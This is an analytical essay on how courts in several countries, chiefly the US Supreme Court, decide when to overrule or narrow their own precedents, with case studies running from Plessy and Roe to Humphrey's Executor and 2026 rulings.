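In the United States, the federal courts of appeals also sit in panels, usually of three, but a panel cannot overrule an earlier panel's ruling and must follow it until the full court, sitting *en banc*, or the Supreme Court displaces it. The appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has seventeen judgeships. Two judges on a panel can make a rule for all seventeen, but if every seat is filled and no judge steps aside, nine must vote to rehear a case before the full court can reconsider that rule. Full-court hearings occur in well under one case in a hundred.

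A new judge on such a court has much more influence over open questions than over settled ones. If she thinks an earlier panel was wrong, she can say so in her opinion and urge the full court to take the case, but she must apply the ruling in the meantime. New appointments change settled law only when the newcomers and their allies make up a majority of the whole court, which can then overrule a good deal quickly. Chance also matters considerably, because the first panel to reach a question settles it for later panels. The western appeals court adds a further element of chance. It has 29 judgeships, too many to sit together comfortably, so its "full court" is normally the chief judge and ten others drawn by lot, and six of those eleven can overrule a precedent.

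Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has two Senates of eight judges each, which hear separate cases. By statute, a Senate that wants to depart from a legal view on which the other based a decision must refer the question to the Plenum, which consists of both Senates. In 2006 the First Senate held that the armed forces could not use military weapons inside Germany, even to help in a disaster. The Second Senate later wanted to depart from that view and had to refer the question to the Plenum, which decided in 2012 that the armed forces could use such weapons in exceptional situations of catastrophic scale.

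The duty to refer a case to the Plenum covers only conflicts between the two Senates. A Senate may drop its own earlier view by an ordinary vote, so when several of its judges leave (they serve a single term of up to twelve years), their replacements need no permission from the Plenum to change course. A Senate can also avoid a referral by denying that there is a conflict. In 1993 the Second Senate wrote, in a judgment on abortion, that the law may not treat a child's existence as a form of damage. Four years later the First Senate allowed courts to make doctors pay for the upkeep of children born after medical mistakes. The Second Senate protested that its statement had been part of the basis for its decision and that the Plenum had to decide. The First Senate called the statement a dictum, decided for itself that no referral was needed, and went ahead.

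The European Court of Human Rights does not regard itself as formally bound by its past judgments, but says it should not depart from them without good reason. A seven-judge Chamber that might contradict the Court's case law must pass the case to a Grand Chamber of seventeen. The Court refused to require the United Kingdom to give legal recognition to transgender people's change of gender in 1986, in 1990 (by ten votes to eight) and in 1998 (by eleven to nine). In *Goodwin* (2002) the Grand Chamber unanimously held the opposite, citing changed social conditions and a continuing international trend toward recognition. But a new full-time court with many new judges had replaced the old one in November 1998. Because the earlier votes were so close, the new judges might have reversed the result even without that trend.

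### India's larger benches

India's Supreme Court now has 38 sanctioned posts, and its judges mostly sit in benches of two or three. Makhija, a senior advocate at the Court, sets out its rule on overruling in a 2026 column for the *Indian Express*. In *Dawoodi Bohra* (2004), five judges held that a bench which doubts an earlier decision by a bench of the same size or larger should refer the question to a larger one. The rule counts the judges who sat, regardless of how many agreed, and the Court confirmed in 2022 that a seven-judge bench divided four to three prevails over a unanimous bench of five.

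Makhija complains that the Court nevertheless keeps reversing itself. Her main example is its rulings on a 2013 law on compulsory purchase of land, which cancelled certain old acquisitions if the government had not taken possession "or" had not paid compensation. In the *Pune* case of 2014, three judges sided with the landowners, holding that the government had not "paid" an owner if it had only put the money in its own treasury. Many old acquisitions therefore lapsed. In February 2018 another bench of three declared, by two votes to one, that *Pune* had overlooked the law and was not binding, although a bench of that size had no power to overrule it. Within weeks a third bench of three objected, and the question went to a bench of five.

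Justice Arun Mishra, who had written the 2018 ruling, presided over the five-judge bench and declined to step aside. The bench unanimously overruled *Pune* in *Indore Development Authority* in March 2020. It read "or" as "and", so that an acquisition lapsed only if the government had neither taken the land nor paid for it. Makhija reports a widespread perception that Mishra had imposed his personal philosophy. She wants a larger bench to reverse the decision.

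She thinks *Pune* was right and *Indore* wrong, but there is an argument against *Pune*: it let an owner refuse the money and then have the acquisition cancelled because nobody had paid him. Her complaint about the process is harder to dismiss, although it combines two different failures. In 2018 a bench ignored the larger-bench rule. In 2020 the Court followed the rule, but the law still reversed within six years, and the presiding judge had already committed himself to a position. The rule sets how many judges must sit but not which ones, and in India the Chief Justice chooses them. It also requires no reason for overruling beyond disagreement.

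Makhija's other recent example is closer to the 2018 failure. In January 2026, two judges hearing bail applications sidestepped a 2021 decision by three judges, which had treated long detention before trial as a ground for bail. In May, a different pair of judges objected that the 2021 decision bound any bench of two. One of the January judges has since referred the conflict to a larger bench. Makhija's column is good evidence that the rule can fail, but it provides little evidence of how often, because she offers no reliable count of such reversals.

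### Counting rulings instead of judges

The civil-law tradition, which covers most of continental Europe and Latin America, relies more on legal codes. In the classic version of its doctrine, no single decision binds later judges, but a line of decisions that all go the same way carries weight. French lawyers call such a line *jurisprudence constante*, or settled case law. Louisiana inherited much of its private law from France and Spain, and its Supreme Court says such a line has considerable persuasive authority, while one decision alone does not bind.

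Until a reform in 2021, Mexico's Supreme Court created binding case law mainly by deciding the same point the same way five times without a contrary ruling in between. When the full court of eleven sat, each of the five decisions needed at least eight votes. A single contrary ruling with eight votes was enough to end their binding force.

One new judge can do little damage to settled case law of this kind, because a ruling that breaks with it looks like an exception and isn't binding until others follow it. But a single sound decision isn't protected either. A commitment has to last through several cases before it binds anyone, and if the judges who made it leave before then, their successors may treat the question as open.

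### When the whole court sits

| Court | Votes that can make a ruling | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 1898–1966 | 3 of 5 | an Act of Parliament |
| UK Supreme Court | 3 of 5 | by practice, 4 of at least 7 |
| US court of appeals with 17 judges | 2 of 3 | 9 of 17 |
| Indian Supreme Court | 2 of 2 | a majority of a larger bench |
| German Constitutional Court | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 in the same Senate; the Plenum if the other Senate objects to the ruling |
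| European Court of Human Rights | 4 of 7 | 9 of 17 |
| High Court of Australia, full bench | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Requiring a larger bench to overrule a precedent mainly prevents two or three unusual judges, assigned to a case by chance, from changing the law. It protects less against turnover, because once most of the court disagrees with a ruling, the requirement only delays its overruling. When the whole court made the ruling, there is no larger bench to refer the question to.

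The High Court of Australia is in that position, since all seven judges normally sit when someone asks it to depart from a constitutional ruling. One change of judge was enough to prompt the second challenge to the Territory senators in 1977. The High Court relies on a list of considerations to restrain it. Barnes and Roberts, in *The Limits of Weakened Stare Decisis*, trace the usual list to *John v Federal Commissioner of Taxation* (1989), which drew on an earlier judgment by Gibbs. The judges ask:

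- whether the earlier ruling rested on a principle that the Court had carefully worked out over a significant succession of cases
- whether the judges in the earlier case differed in their reasoning
- whether the ruling had achieved nothing useful and caused considerable inconvenience
- whether people had acted on it in a way that counts against reconsidering it

Barnes and Roberts quote Edelman's remark that the answers rarely settle the matter and can conflict. The Court has also long been more willing to reopen constitutional rulings than others, because Parliament cannot correct them by passing a law.

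The High Court of Australia's *NZYQ v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2023) concerned a stateless Rohingya man whom the government could not deport and believed it could not release. In *Al-Kateb v Godwin* (2004), the Court had held by four votes to three that the Migration Act allowed the government to detain such people indefinitely, and that the constitution permitted this. In *Liberty, punishment and the power to detain*, John, Langbien and Verma (2023) describe how the Court adjourned at the end of the hearing and returned sixteen minutes later to announce that the man's detention was unlawful. Barnes and Roberts count 153 people released as a result.

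None of the seven judges who decided *Al-Kateb* was still on the Court. The new bench considered the two parts of the old decision separately, rather than simply declaring that the three dissenters had been right. It refused to reopen the 2004 reading of the Migration Act, partly because Parliament had relied on that reading and implicitly endorsed it, but it unanimously overruled the constitutional part. Sanderson and Malone (2024) explain in *NZYQ* that the main reason was a line of cases, beginning with *Lim* in 1992, which limits the government's power to detain people without a court's order. The judges thought *Al-Kateb* increasingly looked like an outlier from that line. Legislative reliance still carried some weight on the constitutional question, but less than on the statutory one.

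This reasoning is close to the civil-law idea of settled case law, because the judges measured one ruling against a line of others. They could therefore present the overruling as loyalty to the Court's past decisions as a whole. The claim has some substance, since High Court judges, including some long departed, had built much of that line. But it is hard to test, because judges who dislike a ruling can often find a line of cases that the ruling does not fit.

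The John factors do not seem to have made overruling rare recently. Barnes and Roberts list three more constitutional rulings that the Court abandoned between 2023 and 2025, all more than forty years old. But in 2025 the Court unanimously refused to reopen two others, one from 2004 and one from 2022. Four votes would have been enough to overrule either, so something other than the number of judges required protected them.

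## The reasons the US Supreme Court gives for overruling

US Supreme Court justices customarily explain why they are overruling an earlier decision, and since at least 1984 the Court has said that they need a reason beyond disagreeing with it. In *Janus v. AFSCME*, a 2018 case about union fees, the Court listed five factors to consider: the quality of the earlier ruling's reasoning, the workability of its rule, its consistency with related decisions, developments since the ruling, and reliance on it. Murrill (2018), in *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent*, surveyed how the Court had applied these factors and found its decisions hard to predict, partly because the Court has never said how much each factor weighs or whether the list is complete.

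### The five factors

The justices assess the *quality of the reasoning* by re-examining the arguments in the old opinion. In 1940 the Court allowed public schools to make children salute the flag, on the grounds that the salute promoted national unity and that legislatures should settle such disputes. Three years later, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, Justice Robert Jackson answered both arguments. He wrote that the Bill of Rights had put freedom of speech beyond the control of legislatures, and that American government, unlike authoritarian regimes, does not pursue unity by coercion. Because the evidence for this factor is the old opinion itself, the factor is hard to separate from the question of whether the ruling was wrong.

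A rule is *unworkable* if other judges cannot apply it consistently, and the evidence is how they have applied it. In 1976 the Court held that Congress could not regulate the pay of state employees who performed the traditional functions of government. Lower courts then had to work out which functions were traditional, and they decided that licensing drivers was a traditional function but regulating traffic was not. The Court abandoned the test in 1985, in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority*.

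A ruling can fail the test of *consistency* by clashing with later decisions or by breaking with earlier ones. In 1995 the Court overruled a five-year-old decision that had let the federal government use racial classifications more freely than the states could, saying it was restoring an older line of cases. Judges do not always agree on which line of cases is authoritative. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), Kennedy's majority opinion overruled a 1986 decision that had allowed states to punish gay sex, saying the earlier decision conflicted with two rulings from the 1990s. Justice Antonin Scalia answered in dissent that a third ruling from that decade had undermined those two.

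*Changed facts* matter when the old ruling depended on the earlier facts. The Court held in 1967, and again in 1992, that a state could not make a retailer collect sales tax unless the retailer had a physical presence there. By 2018, because of online shopping, states were losing up to $33 billion a year under this rule, and the Court overruled both decisions. A change in understanding can also count. When the Court rejected school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it cited psychological research on the harm segregation does, which the judges who approved segregated railway carriages in 1896 may not have known about.

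*Reliance interests* count in favour of keeping a ruling, even a flawed one. They are strongest when people have signed contracts or bought property because of the ruling, while reliance on rules of evidence and procedure carries little weight. A court can look for contracts, investments and statutes that assume the old rule. Some justices also count reliance by society at large, which is much harder to document.

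### Why constitutional rulings are easier to overrule

The US Supreme Court, like the High Court of Australia, is more willing to reconsider constitutional rulings than other rulings because ordinary legislation cannot correct them. A constitutional amendment can, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Murrill counts only five rulings that amendments have ever reversed. Justice Louis Brandeis defended this approach in a 1932 dissent, and a majority of the Court later adopted it. American judges of the founding era had largely rejected this distinction between constitutional and statutory rulings.

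*Kimble v. Marvel* (2015) shows how much more reluctant the Court is to overrule its readings of statutes than its readings of the Constitution. The inventor of a Spider-Man toy wanted royalties for the years after his patent expired, but a 1964 ruling barred them. Critics had long called that ruling bad economics. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, kept it anyway because Congress had passed up several chances to change the patent law in the half century since. She wrote that the Court would need a "superspecial justification" to overrule it.

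The difficulty of amending the Constitution is a good reason for the Court to overrule constitutional decisions more readily than others. But presidents and senators care about a nominee's views mostly because of constitutional questions, so precedent restrains new justices least on the questions that mattered most in choosing them.

### Whether error is enough

The Court's best-known statement of the demanding view comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). In a joint opinion, Justices Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter wrote that overruling should rest on a "special reason over and above the belief that a prior case was wrongly decided". Lawyers call such a reason a *special justification*. Under this view, a new majority could overrule a case because lower courts cannot apply its rule, but not merely because it believes the old majority misread the Constitution.

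In *Janus* the Court required only "strong grounds" for overruling a precedent. Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, objected to paying about $45 a month to a union he had not joined. A 1977 ruling, *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education*, allowed such fees if they covered the cost of bargaining but not the union's politics. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five justices, first criticized *Abood*'s reasoning, arguing that the 1977 Court had relied on cases about private employers and given too little thought to the free speech of public employees. He added that nobody could draw a precise line between bargaining costs and other spending, and that the ruling had become inconsistent with the Court's other free speech decisions.

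Unions and public employers had written the fees into contracts in reliance on *Abood*. Alito replied that the contracts would expire within a few years and that free speech mattered more. He also said that the Court's recent criticism of *Abood* had put the unions on notice. Kagan, in dissent, found no special justification in these arguments. She called the notice argument bootstrapping because the majority was citing doubts it had itself raised in two recent opinions.

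The justices wrote five opinions in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), a case about non-unanimous juries. Schietzelt's *Wrong Enough to Fix* (2023) uses them to examine how the justices measure a precedent's wrongness and how much weight they give it. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that demonstrably mistaken precedents must be overruled, because stare decisis lets judges put them above the text of the Constitution. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reduced the factors for overruling to three questions, which the Washington Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court Justices Continue to Debate When to Overturn Bad Precedent* (2020) sets out. They are whether the earlier decision is "not just wrong, but grievously or egregiously wrong", whether it has done significant harm, to the law or in the world, and whether overruling it would unduly disrupt people who relied on it.

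Justices of every persuasion seem to set a higher standard for overruling when they like the precedent. Alito dissented in *Ramos*, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and, for the most part, by Kagan. He complained that the majority had lowered the standard for overruling and dismissed the reliance of two states that had conducted thousands of trials under the old rule. He had supported overruling in *Janus* and would do so again in 2022. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had dissented in *Janus*, wrote in her *Ramos* opinion that overruling was "not only warranted, but compelled".

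Gentithes argued in 2020 that the Court had radically weakened stare decisis. He wrote that it used to let a badly reasoned precedent stand unless there was a practical reason to overrule it, but now treats poor reasoning as reason enough. He thought this restrained judges very little, since a judge can always find reasoning she considers poor in a decision she dislikes. He also predicted that new justices might endorse a weak version of stare decisis while they overruled old decisions, then adopt a strong version to protect their own.

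Gentithes's claim that poor reasoning is sufficient for overruling goes somewhat further than the Court's own account. The majority in *Janus* and *Ramos* also discussed other factors, and Murrill, writing after *Janus*, still concluded that disagreement with a precedent's reasoning did not appear to be enough by itself. Overruling a case for its poor reasoning is also not wholly new, as the flag-salute case shows. But Gentithes is right to emphasize the quality of the reasoning. A judge who thinks a precedent is poorly reasoned will usually also think it fits badly with better-reasoned cases, so one objection can count under several factors.

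Much of the dispute is over whether the *gravity* of an error counts as a reason to overrule beyond the error itself. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, supports counting it. If overruling always required new facts or a breakdown in the rule, a justice who joined the Court in 1897 and saw exactly what was wrong with *Plessy* would have had to follow it. *Casey* said that *Brown* rested on a changed understanding of the facts. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) answered that *Plessy* was egregiously wrong on the day it was decided and that the Court should have overruled it at the first opportunity. That seems plainly right about *Plessy*. But "egregious" has no agreed measure, and a judge convinced that a constitutional ruling is wrong on a subject she cares about will rarely think it only slightly wrong.

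### *Casey* and *Dobbs* on the same precedent

*Roe v. Wade* (1973) protected a woman's right to an abortion until the fetus is viable, or able to survive outside the womb, and set separate rules for each trimester of pregnancy. By 1992 only one of the seven justices in its majority, Harry Blackmun, was still on the Court, but in *Casey* five justices kept *Roe*'s central holding. Presidents who opposed *Roe* had appointed three of the five, O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter. These three replaced the trimester rules with a ban on "undue burdens" before viability and kept the rest "with whatever degree of personal reluctance any of us may have".

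This is about as clear a case as American law has of new judges deferring to departed ones. It is not perfectly clear, because the three justices never said they would have dissented in 1973, and they partly defended the right on its merits.

*Dobbs* concerned a Mississippi ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks, well before viability. Six justices upheld the ban, and five of them overruled *Roe* and *Casey*. Roberts, the sixth, would have discarded only the viability line.

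| Question | *Casey*, 1992 | *Dobbs*, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Was *Roe* well reasoned? | The authors had reservations, which stare decisis helped to outweigh | No: it had no basis in the Constitution's text, in history or in precedent |
| Could courts apply the rule? | Yes, *Roe* had required judgment but had not proved unworkable | No, appeals courts disagreed about what an undue burden was |
| Did it fit other law? | Yes, later decisions had not weakened it | No, abortion cases had bent other rules, such as who may sue on another person's behalf |
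| Had the facts changed? | Viability came earlier than in 1973, which affected only the timing | Both sides cited social changes, but legislatures should weigh them |
| Had people relied on it? | Yes, in their relationships and in women's working lives | Not in the concrete way that people rely on rules about property and contracts |
| What about the Court's standing? | Overruling under political pressure would damage it | The Court must not let the public's likely reaction affect its decision |

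Some of the evidence in 2022 was new. The undue-burden test did not exist before *Casey*, so nobody could have known in 1992 how it would work. Over the next thirty years, the appeals courts split over parental notification and over how much a law could lengthen the journey to a clinic before it became a burden. They also disagreed about whether to weigh a law's benefits, and Roberts's opinion in *June Medical*, which no other justice joined, made that dispute worse. These disagreements are a fair objection to *Casey*'s test, though a court could have answered it by writing a clearer test.

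On reasoning and reliance, the Courts that decided *Casey* and *Dobbs* had mostly the same material but applied different standards. In his majority opinion in *Dobbs*, Alito complained that neither side in *Roe* had asked for the trimester scheme, and that the Court had never explained why a state's interest in fetal life should begin to prevail at viability, a point that depends on the quality of the nearest hospital. Scholars who favoured abortion rights had made similar criticisms in the 1970s. The *Casey* Court knew of these criticisms but gave them less weight than the *Dobbs* Court did.

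Reliance had, if anything, grown. *Casey* conceded that abortion is usually a response to an unplanned pregnancy, so few people arrange their affairs around it as they would around a lease. But it counted a looser kind of reliance, by people who for two decades had "organized intimate relationships" on the assumption that abortion was available if contraception failed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, objected that there was no evidence of this. His view prevailed in *Dobbs*, where Alito wrote that courts are not equipped to measure such effects. If courts count only contracts and property, they will nearly always find more reliance on a commercial ruling than on a ruling about personal liberty, however deeply people have built the latter into their lives.

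The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected *Casey*'s account of precedent, calling it an "exceptional version of stare decisis" that the Court had never applied before or since. *Casey*'s higher standard for overruling could not protect *Roe*, because that standard was also a precedent that five justices could overrule.

### *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*

In 2001 the Court voted five to four, in a case usually called *Colorado II*, to uphold limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. On 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, six justices struck the limits down and overruled *Colorado II*. By then all five justices in the 2001 majority had left the Court, and Thomas was the only one of the four dissenters who remained.

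The appeals court had upheld the limits because the Supreme Court had not overruled its 2001 decision, according to a summary by the FEC, the agency that enforces the limits. But most of the appeals judges questioned the 2001 decision.

Kavanaugh, writing for the Court, first said that later cases had already undermined *Colorado II*. He then applied a version of his three questions from *Ramos* in case it still had any force. He wrote that the Court has "sometimes broadly phrased the issue" as one of special justification. To show how serious the error was, he relied first on Thomas's 2001 dissent, which he called persuasive at the time and vindicated since. He added that the Court now scrutinises such limits more strictly and considers other rules, on disclosure and on earmarking donations for a particular candidate, enough to stop donors from evading the cap on gifts to candidates.

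He argued that the limits had helped weaken parties relative to outside groups. Political action committees raised over $15.7 billion in the 2024 election cycle, while parties raised $2.7 billion. He gave no weight to the outside groups' reliance on a ruling that had given them an unfair advantage.

Kagan replied for the three dissenters that this analysis mainly explained "why the majority, had it been the majority in 2001", would have decided the other way. She argued that the standard of review was the same one the Court had used for fifty years, that *Colorado II* had mentioned the disavowed idea that money buys "undue influence" only in passing, in a parenthesis, and that the Court's own decision in *Citizens United* (2010) had helped create the outside groups' advantage. She thought the one real change made the limits more necessary. Since the Court abolished the cap on a donor's total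 contributions in 2014, a single donor has been able to give over $550,000 through a joint fundraising committee, most of which can end up with the national party. Without the limits, the party could spend that money on the campaign of a candidate to whom the donor may give only $7,000 directly.

Kavanaugh's argument from inconsistency is stronger than she allowed. The 2014 decision treated disclosure and earmarking rules as good substitutes for a broader limit, which is hard to reconcile with *Colorado II*. But that decision was five to four and came after Alito had replaced O'Connor, who had been in the *Colorado II* majority. If new justices decide related cases their own way and then cite those cases against an old ruling, the inconsistency is real but not independent of the change of judges. In Law Week Colorado's *Beyond the headlines*, the litigator Brian Underwood warned that the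 law becomes less stable when the Court revisits precedents largely because it believes they were wrong.

### A change of judges as a forbidden reason

Dissenters have charged that the Court overruled a precedent because new justices had arrived, but no majority opinion gives that as its reason. Justice Potter Stewart made the charge in *Mitchell v. W.T. Grant Co.* (1974), which upheld a Louisiana procedure that let a shop have a customer's household goods seized before he had a chance to object. Two years earlier, Stewart had written the opinion in *Fuentes v. Shevin*, which required a hearing first. Only seven justices took part in *Fuentes*, and they divided four to three. In *Mitchell*, the three *Fuentes* dissenters and two recent arrivals, Lewis Powell and Rehnquist, formed the majority.

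The majority said that it was distinguishing *Fuentes*. Stewart thought it had overruled the case, and that only the Court's membership had changed. He wrote that changing the law on no firmer ground than that invites the public to think the Court little different from the two political branches. In 1975 the Court relied on *Fuentes* to strike down a similar procedure in Georgia, and Stewart admitted that he had exaggerated its demise. *Casey* nevertheless quoted his warning in 1992.

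Justice Thurgood Marshall had a stronger example in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) the Court had barred prosecutors in death penalty cases from presenting evidence of a murder's effect on the victim's family. *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989) extended the bar to what prosecutors say about the victim's character. Both votes were five to four. Justice Byron White had dissented in *Booth*, but he cast the fifth vote in *Gathers* because, he wrote, *Booth* required that result unless the Court overruled it. By 1991 Kennedy had replaced Powell, who wrote *Booth*, and Souter had replaced William Brennan, who wrote *Gathers*. In *Payne* the Court overruled both cases six to three, with White in the majority.

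Rehnquist's opinion in *Payne* noted that the two rulings had been decided by the narrowest of margins over spirited dissents, that lower courts had struggled to apply them, and that they concerned evidence, where reliance is weak. Marshall replied that neither the law nor the facts had changed in four years: "Only the personnel of this Court did." He listed other rulings that would be in danger if a close vote and a vigorous dissent counted against a precedent. Scalia responded that the Court would enshrine power if it instead kept an important constitutional decision with plainly inadequate support merely because it had once attracted five votes.

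O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter voted in *Payne* to overrule *Booth*, and a year later wrote in *Casey* that a new majority's disagreement with a precedent is not enough reason to overrule it. They could defend their votes in *Payne* by saying that *Booth* had proved unworkable, as Souter argued there at some length, though Marshall, who dissented, would have called that an excuse.

Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan made the charge more bluntly in their dissent in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). They wrote that the Court was reversing course for one reason only, "because the composition of this Court has changed". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had voted in 2020 to strike down Louisiana's abortion law, but she died that September, and her replacement, Amy Coney Barrett, provided the fifth vote to overrule *Roe*. Later in 2022, Kagan said publicly that if new members arrive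 and fundamental principles of law suddenly start to fall, people are entitled to wonder whether what they are watching is law. In 2026 she described the party-spending case as part of a "parade" of decisions that overruled settled law because of "a new majority's new outlook on a consequential matter".

One answer is that appointments are a lawful way to change constitutional law. The Constitution has the president nominate justices and the Senate confirm them, and both have always cared how nominees would vote. Murrill cites the legal scholar Michael Gerhardt, who lists choosing justices critical of certain precedents among the ways the political branches can reverse those precedents. Because amendments are so rare, it may be the only practical way. If new justices had to follow every ruling they thought wrong, five justices who once agreed could bind voters for generations.

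This makes it unsurprising that new justices vote differently, but it doesn't give them a legal reason to do so. A president may pick a judge because she dislikes *Roe*, but the judge cannot write in her opinion that *Roe* must be overruled because the president won an election.

Another answer is that a new judge who examines an old ruling and finds it wrong is acting on the error, and her recent arrival only explains why she is there to see it. Justice William O. Douglas made a similar point in 1949, when he wrote that a judge swears to support the Constitution, not the gloss his predecessors may have put on it. This answers the charge of bad faith, but *Casey* implies that stare decisis is meant to restrain exactly the judge who sees an error. The dispute over changes in membership is therefore mostly the dispute over whether overruling needs a special justification beyond error. If error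 is enough, the dissenters have no complaint about newcomers who correct errors; otherwise any judge needs a further reason to overrule, however long she has served.

A rough test of a further reason is whether it persuaded anyone who had supported the old ruling. In *Garcia* it persuaded Blackmun, who had cast the fifth vote for the 1976 rule about traditional functions of government. After watching lower courts struggle with that rule, he wrote the opinion that overruled it, so no change of judges was needed. *Barnette* is a mixed case. In *Dobbs*, the Supreme Court cited it as an overruling in which nothing had changed except that the Court had recognized its error. Three justices from the 1940 majority had changed their minds about the flag salute, but two others had retired. If those two had stayed and kept to their votes, the compulsory salute would have survived by five votes to four.

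None of the justices from the *Booth* majority who were still on the Court changed sides in *Payne*. In *Dobbs* and the 2026 party-spending case, no justice who had supported the earlier decisions could have changed sides, because all of them had left the Court.

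## How a ruling loses force before or without being overruled

A new bench that dislikes an old ruling can stop following it without overruling it. In May 2025 Chief Justice Roberts said at Georgetown University that people misunderstood how often the current Court overrules precedent, which he put at fewer than twice a year on average. Fritze, in *The Supreme Court keeps overturning precedent. It swears that it's not*, accepts his numbers but compares them with a count by the political scientist Lee Epstein, who studied 558 cases from 2005 to 2013 in which advocates had targeted an earlier decision. The Court explicitly overruled a precedent in only 4% of them but departed from one in about 28%, though the second figure is less certain because someone has to judge what counts as a departure.

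### Narrowing and stealth overruling

Re's *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (2014) defines narrowing as deliberately declining to apply a precedent to a case that its best reading covers. Narrowing is hard to tell apart from distinguishing, because a court that narrows a precedent often claims to be distinguishing it.

*Harris v. Quinn* (2014) is a likely example. The justices heard full argument on whether to overrule *Abood*, the 1977 ruling on union fees. Alito spent more than three pages criticizing *Abood*, but the Court kept it and held that it did not "extend" to workers who were partly private and partly public employees. Kagan wrote in dissent that it easily covered them. *Harris* was one of the two recent opinions that Alito cited against the unions four years later in *Janus*.

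Another law professor, Barry Friedman, calls this practice *stealth overruling*. In passages that Re quotes, Friedman says it looks like ordinary distinguishing except that "the distinction is not persuasive", and he compares repeated use of it to slicing a salami until almost nothing is left. He objects mainly that the public cannot see constitutional law changing.

Re doubts that narrowing is harder to notice than overruling, because dissenting justices call attention to it. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Court made it harder for employees to sue over pay discrimination and arguably narrowed a 1986 precedent. Justice Ginsburg read her dissent aloud, the press covered it, politicians campaigned on it, and Congress changed the law in 2009. But Re also observes that the precedent played no part in the public debate, which somewhat supports Friedman. People noticed who had lost but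 not that the Court had cut back an earlier ruling, so they could hardly hold the Court to that ruling. Steve Vladeck, a law professor whom Fritze quotes, similarly says that when only lawyers understand what remains of a decision, it is harder to argue that Congress or anyone else should respond.

A court can weaken a ruling in other ways without openly rejecting it. It can confine the ruling to its facts, so that it governs only nearly identical disputes. It can refuse to extend the ruling to new situations, which is ordinary distinguishing if the situations really are new. It can act against the ruling in an interim order, which settles what happens while a lawsuit continues. It can also stop citing the ruling, but a lack of citations is hard to interpret because older rulings tend to drop out of opinions as newer cases restate their rules, and courts have little occasion to mention a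 rule that nobody challenges.

### *Humphrey's Executor* from 1935 to 2020

*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) went through nearly all of this before the Court overruled it. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to prevent unfair competition, it gave the commissioners fixed terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired Commissioner William Humphrey in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for back pay.

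Nine years before *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court had held in *Myers v. United States* that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and had used sweeping language about his control over everyone who executes the laws. In the later case, the justices unanimously ruled against Roosevelt, distinguishing *Myers* by reasoning that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". They called its work quasi-legislative when it filled in the details of a statute, and quasi-judicial when it heard charges against companies.

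What later justices did to the outcome and what they did to the reasoning are worth following separately.

| Decision | Protection from dismissal | The 1935 reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *Humphrey's Executor*, 1935 | Upheld for trade commissioners | They exercise no executive power |
| *Wiener*, 1958 | Recognised for a commission on war claims | Applied in a paragraph |
| *Morrison*, 1988 | Upheld for an independent prosecutor | Replaced with a looser test |
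| *Free Enterprise Fund*, 2010 | Struck down for a board with two layers of it | Not extended |
| *Seila Law*, 2020 | Struck down for an agency with one director | Restated narrowly and called outdated |
| Interim orders, 2025 | Suspended for two officials during their lawsuits | Treated as doubtful |
| *Slaughter*, 2026 | Struck down for trade commissioners | Overruled |

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court voted seven to one to uphold protection from dismissal for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. The decision extended the outcome of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but Chief Justice Rehnquist abandoned the earlier ruling's reasoning. He wrote that the FTC's powers, even as they stood in 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree", and he asked instead whether the protection unduly interfered with the president's work. Scalia, the lone dissenter, said the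 Court had swept *Humphrey's Executor* into the dustbin. Lawyers could then cite *Morrison* as evidence either that the 1935 ruling remained strong or that it had lost its force.

Roberts wrote the next two opinions. *Free Enterprise Fund* struck down the protection from dismissal given to members of a board that oversees auditors, because the officials who could dismiss them were also protected. *Seila Law* struck down the same kind of protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. Both arrangements were new enough for the Court to say it was merely declining to extend the old ruling.

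But in *Seila Law* the Court also restated the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts that the Court described it as an exception for "multimember expert agencies that do not wield substantial executive power" and said that the 1935 view of the FTC had not withstood the test of time. Together, these statements imply that the exception no longer covered the FTC, the agency for which the Court had made it.

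Whether this narrowed the 1935 ruling depends on whether one thinks a later judge is bound by what the opinion said or by how the case came out. Roberts could say that he was following the opinion as written, since it described an agency with no executive power. But the agency in that case already investigated companies, made rules and brought enforcement actions, and the Court ruled for its member. Anyone who thinks the outcome is binding would expect the next trade commissioner to win too.

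### The interim orders of 2025

In early 2025 President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC without alleging any of the causes the statutes require. District judges ordered the government to reinstate both. In Wilcox's case, the full federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the order, citing the Supreme Court's "repeated and recent statements" that *Humphrey's Executor* remained precedent. In Slaughter's, a divided panel of the same court said the government had "no likelihood of success". Lower courts sometimes narrow the rulings of the court above them, as Re (2016) describes in *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below*, but these judges declined to narrow *Humphrey's Executor*.

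In May 2025, ten days after Roberts's remarks at Georgetown, the Supreme Court suspended the order in Wilcox's case, explaining that the government was likely to show that the labour board exercised considerable executive power. Later that year it suspended the order in Slaughter's case and agreed to consider overruling the precedent.

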